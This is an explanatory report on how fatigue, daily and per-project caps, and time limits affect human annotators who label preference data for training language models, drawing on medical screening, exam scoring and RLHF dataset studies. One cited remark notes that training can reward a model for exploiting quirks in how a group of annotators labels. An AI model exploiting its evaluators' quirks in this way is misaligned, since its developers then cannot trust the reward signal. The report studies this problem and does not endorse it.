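| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Cancer detection didn't change significantly, so the drop in recalls was mostly a drop in false alarms. The specialists became stricter about what justified a recall without getting measurably worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 recalls a year. Differences between the women can't explain the pattern, because it appeared whether specialists read a batch forwards or backwards. Fast specialists choosing long sessions can't explain it either, because it remained when the researchers compared sessions of similar length.

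The evidence on missed cancers is less certain than that on false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 with every five women read (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found that detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 women, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast this with their own result, but their central estimate over 100 women is a 4% fall, so both studies may reflect the same small effect.

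Breaks partly reversed the change. Specialists began the working day with a recall rate of about 5%, and a shorter break during the day also raised it again. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already reported that seven specialists recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Compulsory breaks every half hour would therefore probably have caused more false alarms without clearly increasing the number of cancers found. The 2024 analysis recommends letting specialists read several sets of up to 200 women in a row if they wish. By contrast, British guidance on cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30 minutes.

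These findings apply most directly to annotators who flag unsafe responses. These annotators may flag most freely just after a break, so frequent breaks could add false alarms. Choosing the better of two responses involves no threshold for raising an alarm, so a stricter criterion wouldn't affect the choice in the same way. The mammogram specialists were also unusually practised, each reading at least 5,000 women's X-rays a year, and they chose when to rest. They needed about a minute per case, while comparing two long answers may take five, so a project using this research should go by the two hours rather than the 200 cases.

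### Ten-hour shifts in radiology

Hanna and colleagues studied much longer working days in *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*. They examined a year of quality records from a company whose radiologists interpret scans remotely. A committee confirmed 4,294 major errors in 2,922,377 examinations, a rate of 0.15%. On average, the errors occurred nine hours into the shift, and their number peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours.

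Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This looks like strong evidence against heavy workloads, but a shift with 200 examinations has ten times as many chances for an error as a shift with 20. Suppose the risk per examination never changed. Shifts with an error would still be busier than usual, with an average volume of about:

mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

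Here 60.24 is the standard deviation of volume across all shifts. The actual average of 119 is almost exactly what one would expect if heavy workloads did no harm.

The timing of the errors is better evidence. Only long shifts reach an eleventh hour, so a constant error rate would normally produce fewer errors then than earlier in the shift. But the late peak could also arise if radiologists read more scans, or harder ones, at those hours. Health Imaging notes that a remote practice like this one probably handles more overnight and urgent work than average. The study's totals also combine misses with false alarms. If the peak reflects tiredness, it supports a limit of about ten hours, which an ordinary eight-hour day already meets. The number of consecutive days worked had no significant effect.

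In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with volume by calculating errors per 1,000 examinations. They studied 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging at one American hospital from 2014 to 2020 and counted 643 errors.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 11–19 | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
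| 29 or more | 2.60 |

The rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. That is 2.26 times the lowest rate, or 126% higher, although the paper gives the increase as 226%. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 scans.

The evidence for that particular range is weak. The researchers searched for the cut-off points that separated the groups most sharply, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. They didn't adjust for the difficulty of the scans or the length of the shift, which ranged from six to twelve hours. A larger problem with attributing the differences to fatigue is that people who read more scans in a day also tend to read each one faster. In a nine-hour day, someone who reads 20 scans has 27 minutes for each, while someone who reads 60 has nine.

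An earlier analysis of the same hospital's records, *Impact of shift volume on neuroradiology diagnostic errors*, distinguished errors of perception, in which the radiologist fails to notice something, from errors of interpretation. Perceptual errors occurred on shifts averaging 49.5 scans, compared with 43.3 for interpretive errors. Busy shifts therefore seem to produce misses in particular, though either hurry or fatigue could be the cause. An annotation project with the same pattern might do better to allow more time per task than to shorten the day.

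### The legal limit on cytology slides

Cytology screeners look through a microscope for abnormal cells, most often in cervical smears. US federal regulations (eCFR) cap their work at 100 slides in 24 hours, counting slides from every laboratory where they work. Screeners must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the cases the screener called negative, and reassess it at least every six months.

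Other places have chosen very different limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and 25 to 50 in Italy. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), a document on laboratory standards in New York State, gives 80 for gynecologic slides. If researchers had found a clear point at which accuracy collapses, these limits would probably be closer together.

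Few laboratories come near the US maximum of 100 slides a day. Birdsong (2012) cites a survey of 67 New York laboratories in which 59 reported rates below 50 to 69 slides a day and only three exceeded 90.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested workloads above that level in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. Their three screeners used an imaging system that picks out 22 areas of each slide to check. Regulators allow up to 200 slides a day with this system. Over eight weeks, the screeners worked first at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then toward a target about 15% higher. The screeners' colleagues rechecked all 9,667 slides.

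| Measure | Usual pace | With a higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Hours of screening per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses, as a share of abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The share of misses nearly doubled as the count rose from 11 slides to 21, but this could be chance (P = 0.08). The fall in abnormal findings is more convincing, though less than the paper's P value of under 0.001 suggests. The counts for the three individuals give a combined rate of 8.6%, not 8.3%, and a P value of about 0.02.

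The screeners seem to have become stricter about what they called abnormal. Among the slides they called "atypical", the mildest kind of abnormality, the share that tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer rose from 48% to 59%, so they were probably leaving out the more doubtful cases. In interviews they admitted ignoring subtle signs that would normally have led them to review the whole slide. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. In an article for CAP Today, Elsheikh describes a second study with similar results.

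The experiment is evidence for a limit on pace. Longer hours can't explain the decline, because the screeners spent less time at the microscope in the fast phase. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) compared sites in three large trials of automated screening to try to separate the effects of pace and hours. The automated systems found 81% as many abnormal slides as people did at sites where people screened for less than six hours a day, read at most 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each. At sites without these restrictions, the systems found 107% as many.

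The 2013 analysis suggests that noticing an abnormality depends more on hours worked per day, while recognising a serious one depends more on time spent on the slide. If this also holds for preference work, a daily limit would help annotators notice a wrong date in a long answer, and a longer time budget would help them decide how much it matters. But the sites may have differed in skill as well as workload, so the comparison can't establish either effect. As a compromise, an American Society of Cytopathology task force recommends an average of no more than 70 slides a day, at most seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift, and mandatory breaks (Elsheikh, 2012).

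### Shorter sessions for scoring speech and essays

The closest thing to a direct test of a cap comes from language exams. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 people who scored recorded answers to the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test, under four schedules that varied the length of the working day and of each unbroken session. They scored about 14,000 answers, 5,446 of which already had an agreed correct score.

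Scorers with shorter days or shorter sessions were, on average, more accurate and consistent, and they worked faster. A six-hour day divided into three two-hour sessions produced the most accurate and consistent scoring. Accuracy was high overall, which limits how much a better schedule could improve it. The mammogram specialists also performed well for about two hours, so the two findings are more consistent than they first appear.

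Scoring spoken answers is a better comparison for preference work than searching X-rays, because scorers have to follow an argument and weigh several qualities at once, and most answers have no single decisive flaw. But scorers rate each answer against a fixed scale instead of comparing two answers, as preference annotators do.

This difference matters because raters often become more lenient during long sessions. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) had four English teachers score and comment on 28 student essays in a three-hour session. The teachers gave the last 12 essays higher scores than the first 16, and the last four the highest of all. Essay quality is unlikely to explain this, because two teachers worked in the opposite order to the other two. The teachers also wrote fewer comments as they went on.

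Leniency alone wouldn't damage a preference label, because it benefits both responses equally. The drop in comments is more worrying. If the teachers commented less because they were reading less closely, annotators might also read less closely, which would affect their choices. The study included only four teachers, so it justifies little more than looking for this pattern in preference data.

Mahshanian and Shahnazari also review studies that found no effect. In one by Drave, three people marked essays on screen for four hours and reported feeling tired, but their scores showed no sign of it. In another, from 1955, Bendig asked students to rate their food preferences on a nine-point scale and found no loss of reliability. This task resembles preference labeling, but it took little thought and the session lasted only 20 minutes. The review also describes linguistics experiments in which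 ungrammatical sentences came to sound acceptable after repeated judging. Annotators who read a chatbot's stock phrases all day might similarly stop noticing them.

### Whether people stop in time

Annotators who can leave whenever they like often leave early. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) offered people on Mechanical Turk at least an hour of work on one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing, or identifying the subject of an image. For each task, 30 people had no breaks, 30 occasionally saw a comic, and 30 occasionally played a short game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. The researchers adjusted pay so that the breaks didn't change how much people earned.

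The results below come from converting their regression coefficients into ratios.

| Task | Comic break: tasks done compared with no break | Game break: tasks done compared with no break |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as many | 3.0 times as many |
| Matching database entries | 2.8 times as many | No clear difference |
| Identifying images | No clear difference | About half as many |

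Without breaks, people rated about five Wikipedia articles on average before leaving. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that the game distracted people from the quick image task. The image-task result only just reached significance (P = 0.042) and was one of six comparisons, so it could easily be chance. Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. The experiment therefore shows that a diversion can keep people working, but not whether it improves their work.

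In *Curiosity Killed the Cat, but Makes Crowdwork Better*, Law, Yin and colleagues used a different diversion, giving people something to be curious about during the work. This kept them working longer without lowering their performance. Both experiments address boredom more than fatigue. They also suggest a possible risk for preference projects, because people who would have stopped at the right time may keep working.

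Online workers also take unscheduled breaks. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that they switched to other tasks every five minutes on average, with some signs that more frequent switching hurt performance. An annotator logged in for six hours may therefore have spent far less time judging, or may have spent part of the time labelling for another company, and a cap on logged hours would treat both cases alike.

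Airport baggage screening provides some evidence that people can be trusted to choose their own breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which one group of X-ray screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes and another could stop whenever they wished within 60 minutes. Both groups detected the same share of simulated weapons. Performance declined over time only when bags came through quickly. Similarly, the accuracy of Mechanical Turk annotators stayed nearly flat over months of voluntary work.

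The cytology experiment is less reassuring. When Elsheikh and colleagues asked screeners to go as fast as they felt was safe, the share of slides that the fastest of the three called abnormal fell from 11.7% to 8.2%. All three later said they had set themselves a quota, though nobody had given them one, and two used a timer to keep up. Once people focus on output, they may be poor judges of when their work has begun to suffer.

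The case for capping session length is therefore much stronger for annotators who don't control their working day. A cap gives an employee on a fixed ten-hour shift the rest that a freelancer is already free to take.

### What a tired label is worth

A cap removes labels, so its value depends on how much those labels would have contributed. Suppose an annotator picks the better response with probability p. If a correct choice counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This average is the signal. Random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the signal means that a project needs four times as many labels to see it equally clearly. The value of one label is therefore roughly:

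value = (2p − 1)²

| Accuracy (p) | Value of one label | Labels needed to match 100 labels at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 625 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% cuts the value of each label by 36%, or by 37% under the standard measure of information in a noisy yes-or-no signal. A label at 70% accuracy is still worth almost two-thirds as much as one from a fresh annotator, and discarding it has no benefit by itself.

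An annotator might make ten comparisons an hour for eight hours, with 75% accuracy in the first five hours and 70% in the last three. The project could let the annotator finish the day or cap the work at five hours.

| Policy | Labels | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 80 | 17.3 |
| Five-hour cap, no replacement | 50 | 12.5 |
| Five-hour cap, fresh annotator makes the other 30 comparisons | 80 | 20.0 |

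The cap lowers the total value by 28% without a replacement but raises it by 16% with one. The benefit comes entirely from the fresh labels, so whether the cap is worthwhile depends on their cost.

A fresh label is worth 0.25 and a tired one 0.16, so if a tired label costs $1, it is worth paying up to $1.56 for a fresh one. Suppose a new recruit costs $60 to onboard and also earns $1 per label. At 75% accuracy, the recruit has to produce 107 labels before replacing the tired annotator becomes better value than keeping them. If tiredness lowers accuracy only to 73%, the recruit has to produce 331 labels. Newcomers may also be less accurate than the people they replace. At 68% accuracy, a well-rested recruit's labels are worth 0.13 each, less than the tired annotator's 0.16.

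When a daily cap leaves work unfinished, it is often cheapest to have the same annotator continue the next day, which delays the work but requires no onboarding and loses no skill. A daily cap therefore suits a project that can wait an extra week much better than one with a fixed delivery date or a shortage of qualified people. A cap can create a large need for extra staff. In the brain and spine imaging records, shifts without a recorded error averaged 34 scans, so a cap of 26 would require at least 31% more shifts to read the same number.

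A cap can still be worthwhile in two cases even if the labels it prevents are not replaced. The first arises because training normally gives every label the same weight. A small batch of extra labels therefore helps only if its signal, 2p − 1 (where p is accuracy), is more than half that of the labels already collected. If the existing labels are 75% accurate, the extra ones must be more than 62.5% accurate. Below that level, they add more noise than signal, even if they are right more than half the time.

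A project would also have reason to stop collecting labels from tired annotators if they shared a bias, such as leaning toward the longer response, even if their average accuracy had barely moved. The (2p − 1)² rule assumes that mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out, but mistakes caused by a shared bias would not cancel out.

None of the medical or exam studies suggests that accuracy in preference work would fall by as much as five points within a normal day. The mammography estimates don't rule out a small loss over two hours, and the most alarming results from radiology and cytology come from ten-hour shifts or hurried work. A reasonable starting point would be sessions of about two hours, with proper breaks between them, in a day of six to eight hours. Justifying a tighter limit would require evidence from the project's own labels.

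### Caps that serve other purposes

No one appears to have published an experiment that assigned preference annotators to different daily limits and compared their labels. The well-known public preference datasets don't appear to document a daily cap. A project could run such an experiment fairly simply by randomly assigning annotators to sessions of, say, two, four or six hours, repeating some pairs early and late in each session, and checking whether annotators became less consistent or started to favour longer responses.

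Some limits on annotators' work serve purposes other than accuracy. Google's search raters, who judge the quality of search results, have worked under a limit of 29 hours a week. US health care law treats employees who average at least 30 hours a week as full-time, and large employers risk a penalty if they don't offer full-time staff health insurance. A limit one hour below this threshold makes more sense as a way to keep raters part-time than as protection against fatigue, because 29 hours a week still leaves room for three shifts of nearly ten hours.

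A limit of this kind could make annotators more tired. Someone who can't live on 29 hours' pay may take a second job, perhaps labelling data for another company. The US cytology rule addresses this problem by counting slides from every laboratory where a screener works. An annotation company that caps only its own hours can't easily tell whether an annotator has already worked a full day elsewhere.

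## Limits on how much of a dataset one person labels

An annotator's personal tastes affect their labels even when they aren't tired. If someone who consistently favours bullet points supplies a tenth of the labels, the reward model may learn to score bullet points higher than most users would. A steady worker can stay within a daily cap and still supply a large share of a long project's labels, so preventing this requires a cap on each person's total for the project.

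### How few people supply most of the labels

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Five of the project's 56 annotators supplied about half of the data, which consisted of comparisons between answers and demonstrations of how to search. Judging by the average time per task, the whole job took about 5,100 hours, so the five averaged roughly 500 hours each, or about 64 eight-hour days.

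Roughly 20 annotators accounted for about 80% of the data in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers read samples of these annotators' conversations and kept the better writers on as a regular team, so the concentration was partly deliberate.

Several later public datasets spread the work more widely. PRISM's researchers asked 1,500 people for six conversations each (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). MultiPref, a 2024 dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four labels for every pair, two of them from experts. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators came from 77 countries and regions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Meta collected Community Alignment in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating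 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026).

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 21,548 | 385 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| MultiPref | 227 | about 41,800 | 184 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 121,000–202,000 | 19–32 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |

The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations. The most active completed 249, but contributed less than 0.5% of the comparisons.

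### The effective number of annotators

A headcount overstates the variety of tastes in a dataset when a few people do most of the work. The *effective number of annotators* corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / Σsᵢ²

Here sᵢ is person i's share of the labels. The effective number is 56 if 56 people contribute equally, and close to 1 if one person does nearly all the labeling.

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. Suppose the strength of people's preference for longer responses varies with variance τ². The dataset's overall preference is the average of its annotators' preferences, weighted by each person's share sᵢ of the dataset. If those preferences are independent, the average has variance τ²Σsᵢ², the same as if 1/Σsᵢ² people had labelled equal shares.

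For WebGPT, assume that the top five did 10% each and the other 51 split the remaining half equally, at 0.98% each:

1 / (5 × 0.10² + 51 × 0.0098²) ≈ 18

The true figure is lower if shares within either group were unequal. The same method gives about 31 for Anthropic's 115 annotators, if the early 80% figure also held for the finished dataset.

A project cap would have raised WebGPT's effective number considerably:

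| Cap per person | Effective number | Work moved from the top five | Extra work for each of the other 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | None | None |
| 5% | 42.5 | 25% of the total | 50% |
| 3% | 53.6 | 35% of the total | 70% |
| 1.8% (equal shares) | 56.0 | 41% of the total | 82% |

Most of the gain comes from the loosest of these caps. The 3% cap would have moved about 1,800 hours to people who may not have wanted the work. If they had declined, the project would have needed new recruits or ended up with less data. A 3% cap guarantees an effective number of at least 33, however unevenly people work below the limit, because the effective number is never less than 1 divided by the cap.

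Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't have this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate at which individuals choose the longer response has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With an effective number of 18 annotators, the dataset's rate would typically differ from the wider population's by 10/√18, or 2.4 points. With 54, the difference would be 1.4 points. Random noise in 21,548 comparisons adds only about 0.3 points. Collecting ten times as many labels would reduce the noise to 0.1 points but leave the 2.4-point difference unchanged.

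This arithmetic assumes that annotators' tastes are independent, which may not be true of people who work for the same vendor. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and a company called Translated managed those for other languages. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response clearly better, while Translated's more often gave hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, although easier prompts in Translated's group could also explain the difference. If training is the reason, thousands of annotators share a habit, and limiting how much each person labels would not reduce its effect. Filtering can also remove some of the variety that a large pool provides. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most with one another,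 which removes minority tastes as well as careless answers.

### Whether models learn the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models pick up the habits of individual annotators. They trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, on each of three datasets of annotator-written examples: OpenBookQA (5,457 science questions by 84 people), CommonsenseQA (11,096 questions by 132) and MNLI (402,517 sentence pairs by 380).

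Adding the writer's ID to each example raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA also rose, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but this could be chance (P = 0.12). BERT could also learn to recognise prolific writers from their text alone. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Scores for the top five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 in CommonsenseQA but stayed below 0.5 in MNLI.

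In their main experiment, Geva and colleagues held out every example written by five less prolific annotators, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on the held-out examples. They compared the result with that from a random split of the same size, and did this for five different sets of five annotators in each dataset.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, in points |
|---|---|
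| OpenBookQA | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MNLI | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

The OpenBookQA sets contained only about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are rough, but all five fell by a lot.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some annotators simply write harder questions. They held out one prolific writer's examples at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data while keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in both question datasets. The model had probably learned the writer's habits, since accuracy should not have risen if the questions were merely hard. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its annotators shared the work more evenly.

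These results only partly apply to preference labels. The model identified people by their wording, and an annotator who just picks A or B writes no text. But in Anthropic's 2022 project, annotators also wrote the prompts, so a reward model trained on such data could in principle identify a prolific annotator's prompts and predict that person's preferences.

Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on data from people who supplied none of its training data, and this advice applies directly to preference work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have the same group of annotators train and evaluate a model, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how that group labels.

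### Tests on preference data

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. The reward models predicted 69.6% of choices in the unseen group, compared with 72.4% in the training groups. Guessing would get 50%, so the reward models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller with new people, a much smaller loss than in OpenBookQA. Separate annotators who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test also ranked the finished models in much the same order as the original annotators did.

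The result is reassuring about other annotators from the same sources, but doesn't extend to the general public. All five groups had passed the same screening test, which would tend to select people with similar judgment. The ranking was also an easy test, because the training annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 85% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people choose their favourite of 21 chatbots, then measured how much a representative national sample liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a chatbot that people liked less. Part of this effect comes from having less data, since ten people supply a tenth as many ratings as a hundred. Groups of 100 American men also made worse choices for the whole US sample than mixed groups of 100, so a high effective number of annotators can't make up for recruiting only one kind of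 person.

To isolate the effect of the number of annotators, researchers need to keep everything else the same. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up such a test in *PrefMoE*, using pools of 10, 25, 50 and 100 annotators to compare the movements of simulated robots. They point out that a larger pool brings noisier labels as well as more varied preferences. The noise may be the bigger concern for robot movement, which has a fairly clear goal, such as running without falling. Variety is worth more for questions without such a goal, such as how warmly a chatbot should respond to bad news.

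### What a low cap costs

Annotators become faster with practice, as those in the Mechanical Turk image project did. Experience should matter more in complicated work such as WebGPT's comparisons, which took ten minutes each on average and could involve checking references and marking how well they supported each claim. With a cap of 0.5% per person, a project needs at least 200 people who can do this work, and recruiting and training them costs money.

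Poor annotators are also harder to identify when each person labels fewer items. If someone has judged 19 items with known answers and got 75% right, the margin of error is about 19 points, so their true accuracy could be below 60%. With 184 items, the margin is about six points. *RE-PO* (2025), a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, found a reliable majority in MultiPref and a smaller group whose labels deserved less weight. Such estimates need a reasonable number of labels from each person.

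However, long service doesn't guarantee good labels. Bai and colleagues assumed that good writers would also judge well, and didn't select annotators by the quality of their choices. They later found that their annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The estimated figure in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries was 73%, although the tasks were different.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also suggests that slightly weaker newcomers are still worth having. Leaving out annotators with lower agreement rates didn't improve the reward model. Taking the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so a project can gain some consistency by combining labels instead of relying on experienced annotators.

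### When to favour breadth or experience

How much of a dataset one person should label depends largely on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that annotators who stand in for the designers should be the people most likely to reproduce the designers' judgments, and that difficult factual questions call for expertise. A small, experienced team suits both purposes. If the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, or to give its members a say, representativeness matters more than experience. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and organising each one differently. For example, a few programmers could check all the code while hundreds of people judge tone.

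Whether to favor more annotators or more accurate ones also depends on the number of labels. In the earlier example, the error from personal taste was 2.4 points with an effective number of 18, and random noise is that large when there are only about 450 labels. Length and formatting affect nearly every comparison in a large dataset, so the error from annotators' taste in them is much larger than the noise, and using more annotators helps more than using more accurate ones. On a subject with 100 labels, noise alone is about five points, which strengthens the case for using the most accurate people available.

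One person can also dominate a small subject unnoticed. A 3% cap on WebGPT's comparisons would still have allowed 646 per person, enough to cover every question on a minor topic. A project that wants varied tastes should calculate the effective number of annotators for each subject and language as well as for the whole dataset.

If a dataset is already finished, its owner can limit each person's weight in training. Counting each label from WebGPT's five busiest labelers at about 18% of the normal weight would give each person 3% of the total weight and raise the effective number of labelers to 54. In the same example, noise would grow from 0.34 to 0.42 points, while the error from personal taste would fall from 2.4 to 1.4. Reweighting wastes much of those five people's work, so it is a poor plan for a new project. It also requires a record of who made each label, which Zhang and colleagues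 list as missing from Anthropic's public dataset.

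## Time budgets for each task

Caps on sessions and projects leave open how long an annotator may spend on any one pair of responses. A time budget settles that. It can take four forms, which affect annotators differently:

- A *hard maximum* ends the task or hides the material when the clock runs out. Lascău (2024) notes that clients on crowdsourcing platforms set their own completion times, which annotators must keep to.
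- A *minimum* stops annotators from submitting an answer before a set time has passed.
- A *target average* lets single tasks run long, provided the annotator's overall pace stays near a set figure.
- A *pay rule* can work as a budget without any clock, because a fixed fee per task makes every extra minute cost the annotator money.

A bonus for correct answers may do little to change the last of these. Suppose each judgment pays $1.50, plus another $1.50 if it is right, and an annotator is right 60% of the time after three minutes and 64% after six. Taking six minutes raises the expected pay per judgment from $2.40 to $2.46, but it cuts hourly earnings from $48 to about $25.

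### Accuracy and time in theory

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. As an annotator reads, each detail nudges them toward one response or the other. On average the nudges favour the better response, but any single one may mislead. After a time T, the evidence has an average total of vT and a standard deviation of s√T, where v is the strength of the evidence per minute and s is the noise. The annotator chooses correctly if the total comes out positive, so with a fixed deadline:

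accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the middle of the bell curve into a probability. Because of the square root, halving the time reduces an annotator's advantage over guessing by much less than half.

If annotators get a difficult comparison right 80% of the time in 30 minutes, v√T/s is 0.84. With 15 minutes, it falls to 0.84/√2 = 0.60, which gives 72% accuracy. With ten minutes, it falls to 0.84/√3 = 0.49, which gives 69%.

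Shorter budgets also produce more labels per hour. Budgets can be compared using the rule from the discussion of session caps, under which a label with accuracy p is worth (2p − 1)². The last two columns below assume that annotators spend the first five minutes reading the prompt and both responses, and start gathering useful evidence only after that.

| Time per judgment | Accuracy | Value of labels per hour | Accuracy with five minutes' reading first | Value per hour with reading |
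|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 15 minutes | 72% | 0.80 | 70% | 0.66 |
| 10 minutes | 69% | 0.83 | 65% | 0.52 |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 0.87 | 50% | 0 |

Many hurried labels are worth slightly more than a few careful ones if reading time is left out. Once it is included, the best budget is about 27 minutes per task, and a ten-minute limit wastes more than a quarter of the value. A project therefore needs to know how long its material takes to read before setting a time limit, and it should allow more time when responses get longer.

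The formula also assumes that everyone works until the deadline. In a second version of the theory, annotators stop as soon as they find the evidence convincing. The same 80% accuracy then takes 17.6 minutes on average instead of 30, because annotators finish early when the evidence is clear. About 15% of judgments still take longer than half an hour. A target average of 18 minutes leaves room for those slow cases, but a hard limit of 18 minutes would cap accuracy at 74%.

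A target only has this advantage if annotators believe they can safely exceed it on a difficult pair. It can also turn into a quota, like the one that led cytology screeners to report fewer abnormalities.

### Shortcuts under pressure

The formula's biggest omission is that people change their method when they are short of time. An annotator who can't check a claim may judge the response by its length, confident tone or neat formatting instead. In the formula, hurry only adds random error, but annotators who use the same shortcut tend to make errors in the same direction.

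Suppose a ten-minute limit leads annotators to pick the longer response by default in 30% of their judgments, and their other judgments remain 69% accurate. Overall accuracy rises to 78% when the longer response is better, but falls to 48% when the shorter one is better. In the second case, a majority vote will tend to choose the wrong response, and adding annotators will make that more likely.

If the two kinds of pair are equally common, average accuracy falls only from 69% to 63%, which doesn't look like a bias. Projects can check for the problem if they include gold items in which the longer, more confident response is wrong and score those items separately.

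The formula also overestimates accuracy for long time budgets. Its predicted accuracy approaches 100% as time increases, but an annotator who has read both answers and looked up the facts may find no further evidence in another ten minutes.

### Experiments that varied the limit

The most direct experiments come from search engine research, where people judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that limiting the time per document improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds. The full results, in Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, support a narrower conclusion.

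Annotators in the United States and India rated news articles on a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "highly relevant". The experiments compared their labels with those of trained assessors.

| Rule | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Maximum of 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Maximum of 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

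Setting a maximum time made almost no difference. Few people needed more time anyway, since the median untimed judgment took 13 seconds and three-quarters took less than about 27. The thesis also compares the labels with an older set of yes-or-no judgments and reports that agreement improved under a maximum. It puts untimed agreement at 0.28 for Americans and 0.24 for Indians, but its own results list 0.34 and 0.36 for the combined labels. Agreement under a 15-second maximum was 0.38 and 0.35, which is hardly an improvement on the listed results.

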